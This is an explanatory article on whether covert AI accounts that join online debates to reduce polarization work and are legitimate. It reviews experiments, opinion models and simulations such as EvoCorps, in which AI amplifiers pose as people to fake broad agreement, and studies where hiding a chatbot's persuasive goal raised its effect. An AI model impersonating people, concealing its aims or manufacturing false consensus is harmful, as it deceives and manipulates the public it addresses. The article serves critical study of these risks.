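# Covert AI participation in public discussion to reduce polarization: whether it works and whether it is legitimate

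## What covert steering toward consensus means

Covert AI participation in public discussion is the use of AI-run accounts in debates among people who do not know some important fact about those accounts. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write comments that read like those of any forum member, and one operator can run many such accounts cheaply. Many who write about the practice consider it a threat to elections and public trust. Fewer have examined whether it could calm political arguments and help opponents find common ground.

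Suppose a forum thread about immigration has reached three hundred comments and turned hostile. One camp wants fewer arrivals and more deportations. The other wants legal status for people who have lived in the country for years. A new account joins, and nobody else in the thread knows that a language model writes all its posts. It agrees with the first camp that rents rise when a town takes in people faster than it builds houses, and with the second that a family settled for fifteen years is not really a border problem. Then it proposes faster decisions on asylum claims, which both camps might accept, and asks what each would need to see before agreeing, and a few people soften.

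The case is invented, but researchers have tried parts of it separately. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used a chatbot that represented a Democrat and was instructed to acknowledge what is reasonable in the other side's view, admit where its own side gets things wrong and bring up shared values. It was also told, "Do not pretend to be a human or have a family." But in an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, other researchers ran AI accounts without telling users. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed the comments from that experiment.

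### Four things an operator can hide

Covert steering means influencing a discussion while hiding at least one of four things: that the speaker is an AI, who runs it, what it is trying to achieve, or that several accounts are acting together. An operator can hide any of these while being open about the rest.

The account hides that it is an AI. It has an ordinary name and no label in the thread, so readers assume it is a person. If it also poses as a supporter of deportations, its concession seems to be evidence that at least one such supporter is open to argument. But that supporter doesn't exist, so the reader has learned something false about the other camp, even if every sentence about rents and asylum was true. Labeling the account as an AI would correct this. A disclosed AI is an AI participant that the people it addresses know is artificial.

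The label doesn't identify who runs the account. It might be the forum's moderators, a university, an interior ministry, or a political party that wants immigration out of the news before an election. A proposal for faster asylum decisions should be read differently depending on which of them is behind it.

Even a labelled account with a named operator can conceal its aim. Readers may take it for an assistant that answers questions, when its instructions are to bring the thread to agreement, or to agreement on one particular policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, built a chatbot of nearly this kind. They instructed the model, gpt-5.6-terra, to persuade people on a policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group of participants saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and neither mentioned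 the instructions. (The survey did present the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so a participant could have guessed a good deal.)

Coordination is the last of the four. The operator could add three more accounts to the thread, each apparently from a different side of the debate, and have each reply that the asylum proposal seems fair. Even if every account carried an AI label, a reader might still count four judgements where there is only one. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, studied a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service and defined political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants pose as ordinary citizens acting independently. Astroturfing, which predates language models and doesn't require AI, hides both the operator and the coordination.

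Platform rules draw similar distinctions. The advertising rule in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* bars advertisers from using inauthentic accounts and pages to deceive people about their identity or about the origin, popularity or purpose of their content. "Popularity" covers the three agreeable accounts, and "purpose" covers the hidden aim.

### What "consensus" can refer to

If the operator of the account announced that the thread had reached consensus, that could mean several things. People's positions on immigration might have moved closer together. They might have kept their positions but stopped insulting each other. They might have argued better, giving reasons and answering what others had actually written, which can happen even as the disagreement gets sharper. Or both camps might have accepted a joint statement, such as that officials should decide every asylum claim within six months,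 while still disagreeing about who should get asylum.

A discussion may also appear to move toward consensus without anyone changing their mind, because the angriest people left or because the operator wrote most of the approving comments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term synthetic consensus for the second case, in which an operator creates the false appearance that many independent people agree.

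Apparent agreement matters because people are not very good at checking where it comes from. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the agreeing reports went back to a single source as when the sources were independent, even right after they had said that independent agreement is more believable. In a later study, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, people on a mock social media site weighted the two kinds of agreement about equally when they had seen a few supporting claims, but gave independent agreement more weight as the number of claims grew. This is only partly reassuring, because three or four planted comments in a thread would fall in the range where people were worst at telling the two apart.

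### Measuring polarization

Researchers rarely measure "consensus" as such. Mostly they measure polarization, and there are two main kinds.

Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a question. Surveys typically measure these positions on a seven-point scale. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, uses one for general political views that runs from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative" (Kenworthy, *The Good Society*). The immigration thread could use a scale where 1 means "admit far fewer people" and 7 means "admit far more". If the two camps average 2 and 6 before the discussion and 3 and 5 after it, the distance has halved from 4 to 2.

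In *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, Mehlhaff defines polarization by both the distance between groups and the agreement within them. Suppose the members of one camp answer 1, 2 and 3, and those of the other answer 5, 6 and 7. If an AI account got everyone to move to their own camp's average, the answers would become 2, 2, 2 and 6, 6, 6. The averages would still be 4 apart, but the people nearest the middle would have moved away from it, and the thread would be more polarized by Mehlhaff's definition.

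Affective polarization is how much people dislike or distrust those on the other side, whatever their positions. Two people can want nearly the same immigration policy and still distrust each other. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly someone feels toward a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. The score is the gap between someone's rating of their own party and their rating of the other party, so a person who rates them 80 and 30 scores 50.

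A gap of 50 is about average in the United States. According to the University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization*, which draws on the American National Election Studies, Americans who side with a party gave their own party an average rating of 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024. The gap grew from 22.7 to 49.5 almost entirely because their average rating of the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6.

The thermometer is a crude measure, though. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) warns against reading hatred into a low number, because the question asks only about warmth and favourability. People asked about "the Democratic Party" may also be thinking of its leaders and activists rather than a neighbour who votes for it. People who fill in the survey themselves rate the other party roughly 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer,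 a gap at least as large as many of the effects that experimenters hope to find.

### Reading an experiment

If the immigration thread calmed down after the AI account arrived, that would be little evidence that the account was responsible, because threads often calm down on their own and the operator may have picked one that was already cooling. Random assignment deals with this problem by using chance to decide who gets the treatment and who goes into the comparison group. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in temper, age, politics and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. In a forum, the experimenter usually has to assign whole threads at random, because everyone in a thread reads the same comments and affects everyone else. This makes such experiments larger and harder to run than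 experiments on individuals.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups. Participants discussed one of 60 policy issues with the same persuasive chatbot and rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Support rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no AI label and by 13.1 points, practically the same amount, in the group that saw one. It rose by only 6.3 points in the third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

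Is a difference of six or seven points large? That depends on how much people's answers vary in the first place, and the standard deviation (SD) measures this. To compute it, take each answer's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. If four people answer 40, 40, 60 and 60, the average is 50 and the SD is 10. If they answer 20, 20, 80 and 80, the average is again 50 but the SD is 30. A shift of five points is half an SD in the first group and a sixth of one in the second. Dividing an effect by the SD gives a figure that readers can compare across studies with different scales:

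effect in SDs = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

In the chatbot experiment, the instructions lowered persuasion by 6.77 points (0.25 standard deviations) relative to no label, after statistical adjustment. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group past about a tenth of its members. Effects of about this size are common in research on political attitudes and easy to miss in a small sample.

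One study shows that consensus in one sense can change without consensus in another. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each talked with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned which party the chatbot represented and whether it agreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. The comparison group talked with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Because the experiment tested one-to-one conversation with a disclosed AI, it provides no direct evidence about hidden accounts or groups.

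When the chatbot represented the opposing party and agreed with the participant, the thermometer gap, which had averaged 47.5 at the start, was 5.3 points lower than in the comparison group. The perceived distance between the two parties on the issue was 9.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Participants' own positions did not measurably change. Their writing scored slightly higher on qualities such as responsiveness and elaboration, but they enjoyed the conversation less. At least four weeks later, the effects on polarization had disappeared. The result is a brief success if the goal was to reduce hostility, but not if it was to bring people's positions closer.

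In the same experiment, the gap was also 3.1 points lower when the chatbot represented the participant's own party and disagreed, but mainly because people felt colder toward their own side. This counts as depolarization on that measure, though it isn't obviously an improvement.

Lower hostility may not bring other civic benefits either. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 527 Americans, people who argued their own side of an issue against an AI ended with a smaller gap between their opinions of allies and opponents (0.27 SD smaller after a cooperative discussion and 0.34 SD after a debate). But their support for democratic norms fell by 0.35 SD relative to people who had written an essay alone. Only 58 participants were in the essay groups, so the size of that drop is quite uncertain.

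### Why effectiveness and legitimacy meet

Whether covert steering is legitimate, meaning whether anyone has the right to do it to people who have not been told, is a question for ethics and law. Experimental results also bear on it, because the usual defence of a hidden account is that the deception, though regrettable, calms the thread. That defence works only if the secrecy itself contributes to the calming. If a labelled account would have calmed the thread just as well, the operator deceived everyone in it unnecessarily. Testing the defence therefore requires comparing a hidden AI with an open one doing the same job, since an experiment that compares a hidden AI with no AI cannot show whether the secrecy helped.

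Existing comparisons suggest that hiding that a speaker is an AI makes it very little more persuasive, at least when one person reads or talks alone. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. It told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. Together the two versions raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between them was 0.00, give or take about 0.06. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same pattern for written policy messages, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw an authorship label believed it.

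Hiding the aim, however, can make a chatbot more persuasive. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, concealing the chatbot's instructions accounted for about half of its persuasive effect. People who had read the instructions argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The extra persuasion came from people who would have resisted had they known the aim. That makes the secrecy harder to defend, and it is close to what critics mean when they call such influence manipulation.

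It is unclear how far these results apply to the immigration thread. The chatbots were trying to win people over to a policy, and an account that tries to calm both camps might meet less resistance once its aim is known. In the British experiment, 98 to 99% of participants recognized the chatbot as an AI with or without a label, whereas few forum readers would recognize an unlabelled AI comment. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges. Forum users can scroll past a labelled account, and if they do, hiding the label might help more than the experiments suggest. The experiments on false consensus also give some reason to expect that hiding coordination would help, since four accounts would presumably lose most of their influence if readers knew they had a single source.

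Some people hold that this kind of deception is wrong whatever it achieves, so for them even a proven reduction in polarization would not justify secrecy. Schroeder and colleagues assume that well-meaning groups must not use the deception and impersonation that make malicious accounts effective. *EvoCorps* (2026), which designs teams of coordinated AI agents to depolarize simulated discussions, opposes deceptive strategies in any real deployment and requires such agents to be clearly identified as AI. On that view, only the effectiveness of labelled agents is worth measuring.

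## Models and simulations of hidden agents in a discussion

Almost nobody has tested hidden agents that try to calm a real forum. Researchers have mostly used equations, or simulated platforms on which language models play the users. These methods are inexpensive and deceive nobody. They are a reasonable way to work out how covert steering could reduce polarization, and which measurements would fail to distinguish a reduction from some other effect. They provide much weaker evidence about how people would respond.

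### Social proof and the number of voices

Social proof is the tendency to take what others seem to believe as a reason to believe it. This is often sensible, because when strangers reach the same judgement independently, their agreement is some evidence that it is right. The four accounts in the immigration thread appear to provide such evidence but don't, because one operator runs them all.

In the version of their article that *Science* published in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of bots mostly repeated themselves, so a reader or a detection program could spot the copies. A swarm's varied posts make its accounts look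 independent, which social proof depends on.

The article is a policy argument, and its authors present the harms as conditional. They also mention that a human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions. But in one of their scenarios, a synthetic consensus appears to bridge political divides, so that citizens see "a mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus". This is very close to what a depolarizing operator would want, and the impression would be just as false if the operator had good intentions.

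They also worry about a loss that occurs whatever the operator's aims. The average of many people's judgements can be better than an expert's because individual errors tend to cancel out. Copies share the same error, so theirs don't cancel. Suppose a hundred equally fallible accounts each estimate how many asylum claims will succeed next year. If ten of them repeat one operator's estimate, the average is only about as reliable as that of 53 independent people. If forty do, it is about as reliable as that of six.

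### An opinion model with bots in it

The simplest mathematical account of social influence is averaging. In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those they hear. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, they all end up agreeing, but most political arguments don't end that way.

In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added attachment to one's starting view:

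new opinion = s × starting view + (1 − s) × weighted average of the opinions heard

Here s is the weight on the starting view. A person with s = 0 simply averages, and a person with s = 1 never changes their view. When s is between 0 and 1, people influence each other but can still disagree indefinitely.

According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments with people have validated the model in small and medium-sized groups. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes one such experiment, with 30 groups of four people and 15 dilemmas about how confident one should be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff. Participants distributed chips to show how much weight they had given to themselves and to each other. This is decent evidence about how a small group settles a question of judgement,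 but strangers arguing about immigration may behave differently.

Bots fit into the model as participants who never move, much as *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) treats fully stubborn participants. Suppose that two camps start at +1 ("admit far more people") and −1 ("admit far fewer"), and that each camp hears only its own members and the bots. Let m0 be a camp's starting view, b the bots' share of the weight that people don't put on their starting view, and c the bots' position. In each round the camp's opinion m changes as follows:

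new m = s·m0 + (1 − s)·[(1 − b)·m + b·c]

The camp has settled when the new m equals the old one. Solving for m gives

m = [s·m0 + (1 − s)·b·c] / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − b)]

With s = 0.2, b = 0.1 and neutral bots (c = 0), the camp that started at +1 settles at 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71, and the other camp settles at −0.71. The gap between them falls from 2 to 1.43, which looks like successful mediation.

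If the bots are at c = 0.5, so that they favour one side, the camps settle at 0.86 and −0.57, again 1.43 apart.

| Bots' position (c) | Camp starting at +1 | Camp starting at −1 | Gap | Average of both camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | −0.57 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.43 | 1.43 | 0.29 |

The gap stays the same because the bots exert the same pull on both camps, and this cancels when one camp's opinion is subtracted from the other's. The gap is 2s / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − b)], which doesn't contain c. In the last row, the bots are as extreme as the first camp. That camp hasn't moved, while its opponents have come more than halfway to the centre. An operator who reported only the gap could claim the same success in all three cases.

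Measuring how extreme people are wouldn't help either, since the average distance from zero is 0.71 in every row with bots. The difference is in the average opinion, which moves toward the bots. So a study of depolarizing agents needs to report where each camp ended up, or readers can't distinguish mediation from pulling everyone to one side.

The result also depends heavily on s, how attached people are to their starting views. With s = 0.5 instead of 0.2, neutral bots reduce the gap only to 1.82. With s = 0, both camps eventually reach the bots' position, however small the bots' share. If the bots leave, both camps return to +1 and −1 whenever s is above 0.

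If there were no bots and each camp instead gave that tenth of its weight to the other camp, the gap would fall to 1.11, further than with neutral bots. Opponents' views are further away than neutral ones, so they shift each camp's views more. The model has no term for annoyance, so this result assumes that people listen to their opponents without getting annoyed.

The model also has no term for secrecy, which could matter only by changing b, the weight people give the bots. If an AI label halved that weight to b = 0.05, the gap would settle at 1.67 instead of 1.43. If the label changed nothing, as in the one-to-one experiments on AI labels, the operator would gain nothing by hiding the AI. Several accounts that seem independent presumably get more weight than one account would, because of social proof, but experiments would have to measure how much more. The model covers only issue polarization,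 so the two camps could converge without liking each other any better.

### EvoCorps, a simulated depolarizing team

*EvoCorps* replaces the equation's bots with a team of language-model agents in four roles. An analyst monitors posts and comments, estimates how extreme and negative they are, and raises an alert. A strategist chooses the counter-argument and decides how many accounts to use. A leader drafts several replies using a store of evidence and selects the best. Amplifiers then spread the message under varied identities, such as ordinary users, experts and community figures. After each round, the analyst measures what changed, and the strategist uses the results to plan the next one.

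The team's reward has two parts:

reward = −λ1 × (change in average extremity) + λ2 × (change in average sentiment)

The λs set how much each part counts. The reward has no term for truth, so the team does well when comments become less extreme and more positive, whatever their content. In a thread about contaminated drinking water, a false assurance that the water is safe could score better than an accurate warning. The evidence store is only a partial safeguard, because each argument in it has a persuasiveness score that rises when a reply using that argument earns a reward. In the simulation, reasoning didn't visibly suffer as the discussion became calmer. The rate of logical fallacies in ordinary users' comments was 21.7% with the team and 37.2% without it, and comments cited checkable sources slightly more often with the team. But a comment could count as citing evidence even if its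 source was wrong.

The researchers used gpt-4.1-nano and gemini-2.0-flash to simulate 50 ordinary users for 30 time steps. In three of the four main conditions, malicious accounts posted hostile comments on the news and promoted the most extreme ones. One of these three had no defence, another had after-the-fact moderation, in which an AI fact-checker labelled posts and removed those it confidently judged false, and the third had EvoCorps. The table gives the scores of ordinary users' comments, on scales from 0 to 100.

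| Condition | Extremity, step 1 | Extremity, step 30 | Sentiment, step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers, no defence | 19.9 | 44.7 | 33.4 |
| Attackers, no defence | 19.5 | 45.1 | 25.1 |
| Attackers, after-the-fact moderation | 20.6 | 41.8 | 29.0 |
| Attackers, EvoCorps | 18.9 | 31.1 | 39.2 |

Final extremity was 31.1 with EvoCorps instead of 45.1, which is a large difference by the standards of this simulation, and moderation achieved much less. But extremity rose in every condition, so EvoCorps slowed polarization but didn't reverse it. The attackers made almost no difference to final extremity, which reached 44.7 without them. The simulated users became heated on their own, perhaps because their instructions described each of them as "a passionate and emotionally expressive social media user".

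The researchers then removed one role at a time. Without the amplifiers, extremity reached 43.2, almost as high as with no defence at all, and they conclude that amplification is the most important part. But extremity also reached 41.9 without the leader and 41.0 without the strategist, and with a spread of 4.6 points around the 43.2, these results are hard to tell apart. Neither a good argument from one account nor many accounts without a plan achieved much. Removing the amplifiers also removes both a large number of supportive comments and the impression that they come from different people, so the result does not prove that synthetic consensus made the difference. The volume of comments alone might have been enough, since the strategist's instructions called for at least eight accounts in a moderately extreme thread and at least thirty in the worst ones, in a population of 50 ordinary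 users.

The simulated users were also easily swayed by social proof. The researchers gave them profiles of people who start out moderate and whose attitudes depend strongly on friends' reactions and perceived group consensus. One is a delivery worker who watches how friends respond to the news and adapts accordingly. A team that manufactures apparent consensus will do well in a forum of such people. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work on them, but it doesn't measure how common they are in real forums.

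The users also didn't start out in opposing camps, so the simulation doesn't test whether EvoCorps can bring two camps together. The extremity score comes from another language model, gpt-4o-mini, which sorted comments into five classes by how extreme their wording seemed. "Very moderate" counts as 0, "neutral" as 50 and "very extreme" as 100, so even the undefended discussion ended, on average, slightly on the moderate side of "neutral". The score doesn't measure which side a comment took, so, as in the worked example, a team that pulled everyone to one side could score as well as one that mediated.

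The paper's ethics statement requires agents to be labelled and rejects false consensus, but the simulated system is hard to reconcile with either principle. Its amplifiers pose as people, including a fitness trainer from Texas and an engineer from Detroit, and part of their job is to signal broad agreement. The researchers say they used these personas to explore the theoretical limits of influence. That is a fair reason to simulate something they wouldn't deploy, but it means the results apply to a version of EvoCorps that they would forbid. They did not test the version they would permit, with labelled agents, and they acknowledge that users might resist an intervention simply because it comes from an automated system.

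### Other agents and other remedies

Coordinated agents can push opinion in any direction. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 Reddit-like users, with starting positions taken from real Reddit histories, and added 80 agents that argued against the majority's view over 50 rounds. By "programmable" they mean that an operator can shift a population's beliefs toward a target by choosing the number of agents, their timing and their style.

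The shifts varied widely by topic. On capitalism, 35.2% of users ended up against it, compared with 2.0% without the agents. On abortion, 20.0% ended up against it, compared with 7.5%. On feminism, opposition barely rose, from 0.0% to 0.5%, though some supporters became noncommittal. He et al. attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they describe as weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. This doesn't fit their figures very well, because without the agents capitalism had the larger majority in favour (89.4%, compared with 79.5% for feminism). A campaign is of little use if its operator can't predict whether it will shift half a percent of people or a third of them.

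In the capitalism result, the agents also increased polarization by turning a near-consensus into a split. If support counts as +1, no clear stance as 0 and opposition as −1, the variance of opinion rises from 0.15 to 0.88. The same technique might reduce polarization in a divided population, but He and colleagues didn't test that.

In a separate set of runs on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. Visibility also mattered. In a smaller population of 50, a single agent whose posts reached everyone raised the share against abortion from 10.4% to 42.9%. The threshold of 40 therefore seems to depend on how far posts travelled in the larger simulation, and is probably a poor guide to how many such accounts a real forum could have without harm.

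Some of the change in opinion lasted after the agents left. When the researchers withdrew them at step 10, opinion ended one percentage point from where it would have been without them. When they withdrew them at step 30, a difference of 5.5 points remained 20 steps later, apparently because simulated users had begun to pass the new view on to each other. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, by contrast, people drift back as soon as the bots leave. It matters which model is closer to reality, because an operator whose effect fades must keep deceiving the forum indefinitely to maintain it. The effects of Kim and colleagues' disclosed chatbot on real people did fade.

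*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) describes a simulation closer to the mediation case, run mainly with GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers added moderator accounts to networks taken from Twitter and Reddit. Neutral moderators kept an opinion of zero, like the bots at c = 0, while contrarian moderators took the extreme position opposite to the dominant opinion around them. When the network also had six manipulators, both kinds of moderator generally reduced polarization, though not to the level of a network without manipulators, and contrarians did better in highly polarized settings. Without manipulators, neutral moderators reduced polarization somewhat at best, and contrarians could increase it by exposing fairly moderate users to extreme views.

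This isn't encouraging for threads that are angry but not under organised attack. In those threads, showing users randomly chosen earlier posts worked better than neutral moderators. When manipulators were present, making all users somewhat more active helped noticeably, because the manipulators no longer dominated the discussion. A platform could try either measure openly, without fake participants.

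But open reforms have limits too. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six of them on 500 users simulated by GPT-4o-mini and based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. No hidden agents took part. Users posted, reposted and chose whom to follow, and they sorted themselves into partisan clusters without any sophisticated algorithm. The network scored −0.84 on an index where −1 means that all ties stay within a party and 0 means that ties within and between parties are equally common.

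The reform most similar to a calming account was a "bridging" algorithm, which promotes posts that show empathy and reasoning. It improved the index to −0.74 and weakened the link between extremity and popularity, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing posts in order of time spread attention far more evenly but gave extreme users a larger advantage in followers. Promoting posts from the other party had almost no effect. Larooij and Törnberg made each reform stronger than a real platform plausibly could, so they regard the effects as upper limits. Their simulation measured who followed and reposted whom, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind or felt warmer toward the other party.

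Schroeder and colleagues argue that benevolent swarms couldn't simply counter malicious ones, both because deception has ethical limits and because platforms often reward outrage and group identity over nuanced or civil messages, which would put a calm swarm at a disadvantage. They allow for defensive agents under strict conditions, including clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign. Even then, these agents should act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation, because a flood of well-meant synthetic comments could drown out human ones.

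### How well simulated users stand in for people

All of these simulations assume that a language model told to act like a forum user responds roughly as a forum user would. This assumption sometimes holds surprisingly well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the effects measured in people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated adding news posts to people's feeds. Relative to the extra exposure, engagement with news rose by a similar amount to that in a comparable study of real users.

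Models have a worse record at simulating how opinions change in a debate. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three comments from r/ChangeMyView. Each of six language models then simulated every participant individually. When the researchers gave the models a person's real starting view, five of the six showed no systematic bias in either direction, but on average their answers missed the person's final view by about 0.6 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Without the real starting views, the simulations failed altogether, and adding demographic and personality profiles did not consistently improve the results.

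Simulated people changed their minds more often than real people, but by smaller amounts, and most of the models produced too many neutral answers. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The audience of a simulated calming team may therefore be too willing to take a small step toward whatever it last read. Pohl and colleagues also warn that errors can build up over many rounds, so that even simulated opinions that started from real data may drift away from any realistic distribution. EvoCorps ran for 30 steps and He and colleagues' simulation for 50.

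Other studies have found a similar pull toward agreement. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on real data still converged toward neutral positions. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) attributes the problem to the training of standard models, which makes them polite and inclined to consensus, and so bad at playing members of a hostile forum. The EvoCorps users, who had been told to be passionate, moved away from agreement. If the instructions largely determine whether a simulated forum calms down or heats up without any intervention, it is hard to put much trust in the measured size of an intervention's effect.

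Simulated users may also resist at the wrong moments. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared real chatbot conversations with simulated continuations of them. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time when the chatbot had challenged their view and 8.2% when it had endorsed it. A simulator built on gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It tended to dispute claims it judged false, sometimes including the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two Claude models responded to challenges much more like real users, though they pushed back too often overall. Newer models may therefore fix part of the problem, but researchers have to check each one against real people.

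Users' resentment at discovering a hidden agent is harder to check. In the EvoCorps simulation, no user ever learns that the friendly engineer from Detroit was a program, so nobody feels cheated, leaves the forum or starts to suspect the other members. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people who realize how much online speech may come from AI will trust platforms and each other less, and that some will accuse real users of being bots. A depolarizing team could therefore lower hostility for months and then, once discovered, quickly leave the forum more distrustful than before. A researcher could add the discovery to a simulation and record what the simulated users say next, but the result would be a language model's prediction of how people react to betrayal. Testing that prediction would require evidence from people who had experienced such a betrayal.

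## Experiments on contact and deliberation between people

Researchers were running experiments that brought hostile groups of people together decades before language models existed. These experiments measure how much people change when they meet opponents and how long the change lasts. They also offer some clues about what causes the change, and a hidden AI would have to reproduce those causes or find a substitute for them. Almost none of the experiments involved an AI, so they can't show whether a hidden account would calm the immigration thread.

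### The contact hypothesis

The contact hypothesis is the claim that meeting members of another group under the right conditions reduces prejudice against them. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed it in 1954, drawing on studies of desegregated housing and workplaces in the United States. Researchers usually list four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and an authority, law or custom supports the contact. Allport warned that the rule might be "the more contact the more trouble" when contact is merely casual.

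A hostile thread meets few of these conditions. Its members may have equal status, but they want opposite things and are competing with each other.

For a long time, the evidence that contact reduces prejudice looked overwhelming. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 713 samples from 515 studies and found that contact typically does reduce prejudice. The benefit usually extended to the whole group, not just the people met, and it appeared even in studies that didn't meet Allport's conditions. Their later article, *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (2008), tested three explanations: people learn about the other group, become less anxious about meeting its members, and feel more empathy for them.

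However, 95% of the 515 studies did not assign contact at random. Less prejudiced people are more likely to seek out members of other groups, so contact and tolerance will be correlated in a survey even if contact changes nobody. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) therefore kept only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. They found 27 such experiments. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 comparisons they could analyse, by 0.39 SD on average, which is close to the older estimate.

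They were still not convinced because the larger experiments found smaller effects, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results. In the three experiments with analysis plans written in advance, the average effect was 0.016 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Three experiments are few, but newer reviews can draw on many more of this kind.

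| Review | Studies included | Average effect (SD) | Effect in pre-registered studies (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) | 515, mostly not randomized | 0.43 | – |
| Paluck, Green and Green (2019) | 27 randomized, delayed outcomes | 0.39 | 0.02 (three studies) |
| Lowe (2025) | 41 randomized and pre-registered | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Clochard (2026) | 61 randomized, in person only | 0.29 | 0.15 |

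Pre-registration means publicly posting the main features of an experiment, such as its primary outcomes, before running it. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, collected results from pre-registered experiments, whether or not a journal had published them, and counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as primary. The average effect, 0.08 SD, would move a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 54%. Lowe also estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would have a negative effect. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, is more optimistic, finding that the overall effect survives corrections for publication bias. But the pre-registered studies in that review show only about half the average effect. These reviews suggest that contact usually helps, but by much less than researchers believed twenty years ago.

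Which conditions matter is also less clear than it used to be. In Lowe's review, in-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. In Clochard's, programmes with common goals did somewhat worse. But these reviews compare very different programmes, and experiments that deliberately vary one condition tend to support Allport. When Lowe randomly assigned men in India to cricket teams, playing alongside men of other castes improved behaviour between castes, while playing against them did not. In an experiment in Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked in pairs on a ten-minute online task. They became more tolerant even when the partners' answers counted unequally, but the effect lasted only when the answers counted equally.

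Contact over the internet had effects about 0.25 SD larger than contact in person, and six of Lowe's seven online experiments brought together political opponents. Lowe suggests that people may feel less anxious online, but also that they may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A typical experiment of this kind had one Democrat exchange messages with one Republican, a much gentler setting than a thread with three hundred comments, though the results still seem encouraging for forums.

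### Football in Iraq

A programme can make people friendlier to the opponents they meet without changing how they treat other members of the opposing group. The clearest example is the experiment in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020). The Islamic State had driven the participants, Christian amateur footballers, from their homes, and many Christians in the area believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa randomly assigned each team in a two-month league to receive either additional Christian players or Muslim players, who had also fled the Islamic State.

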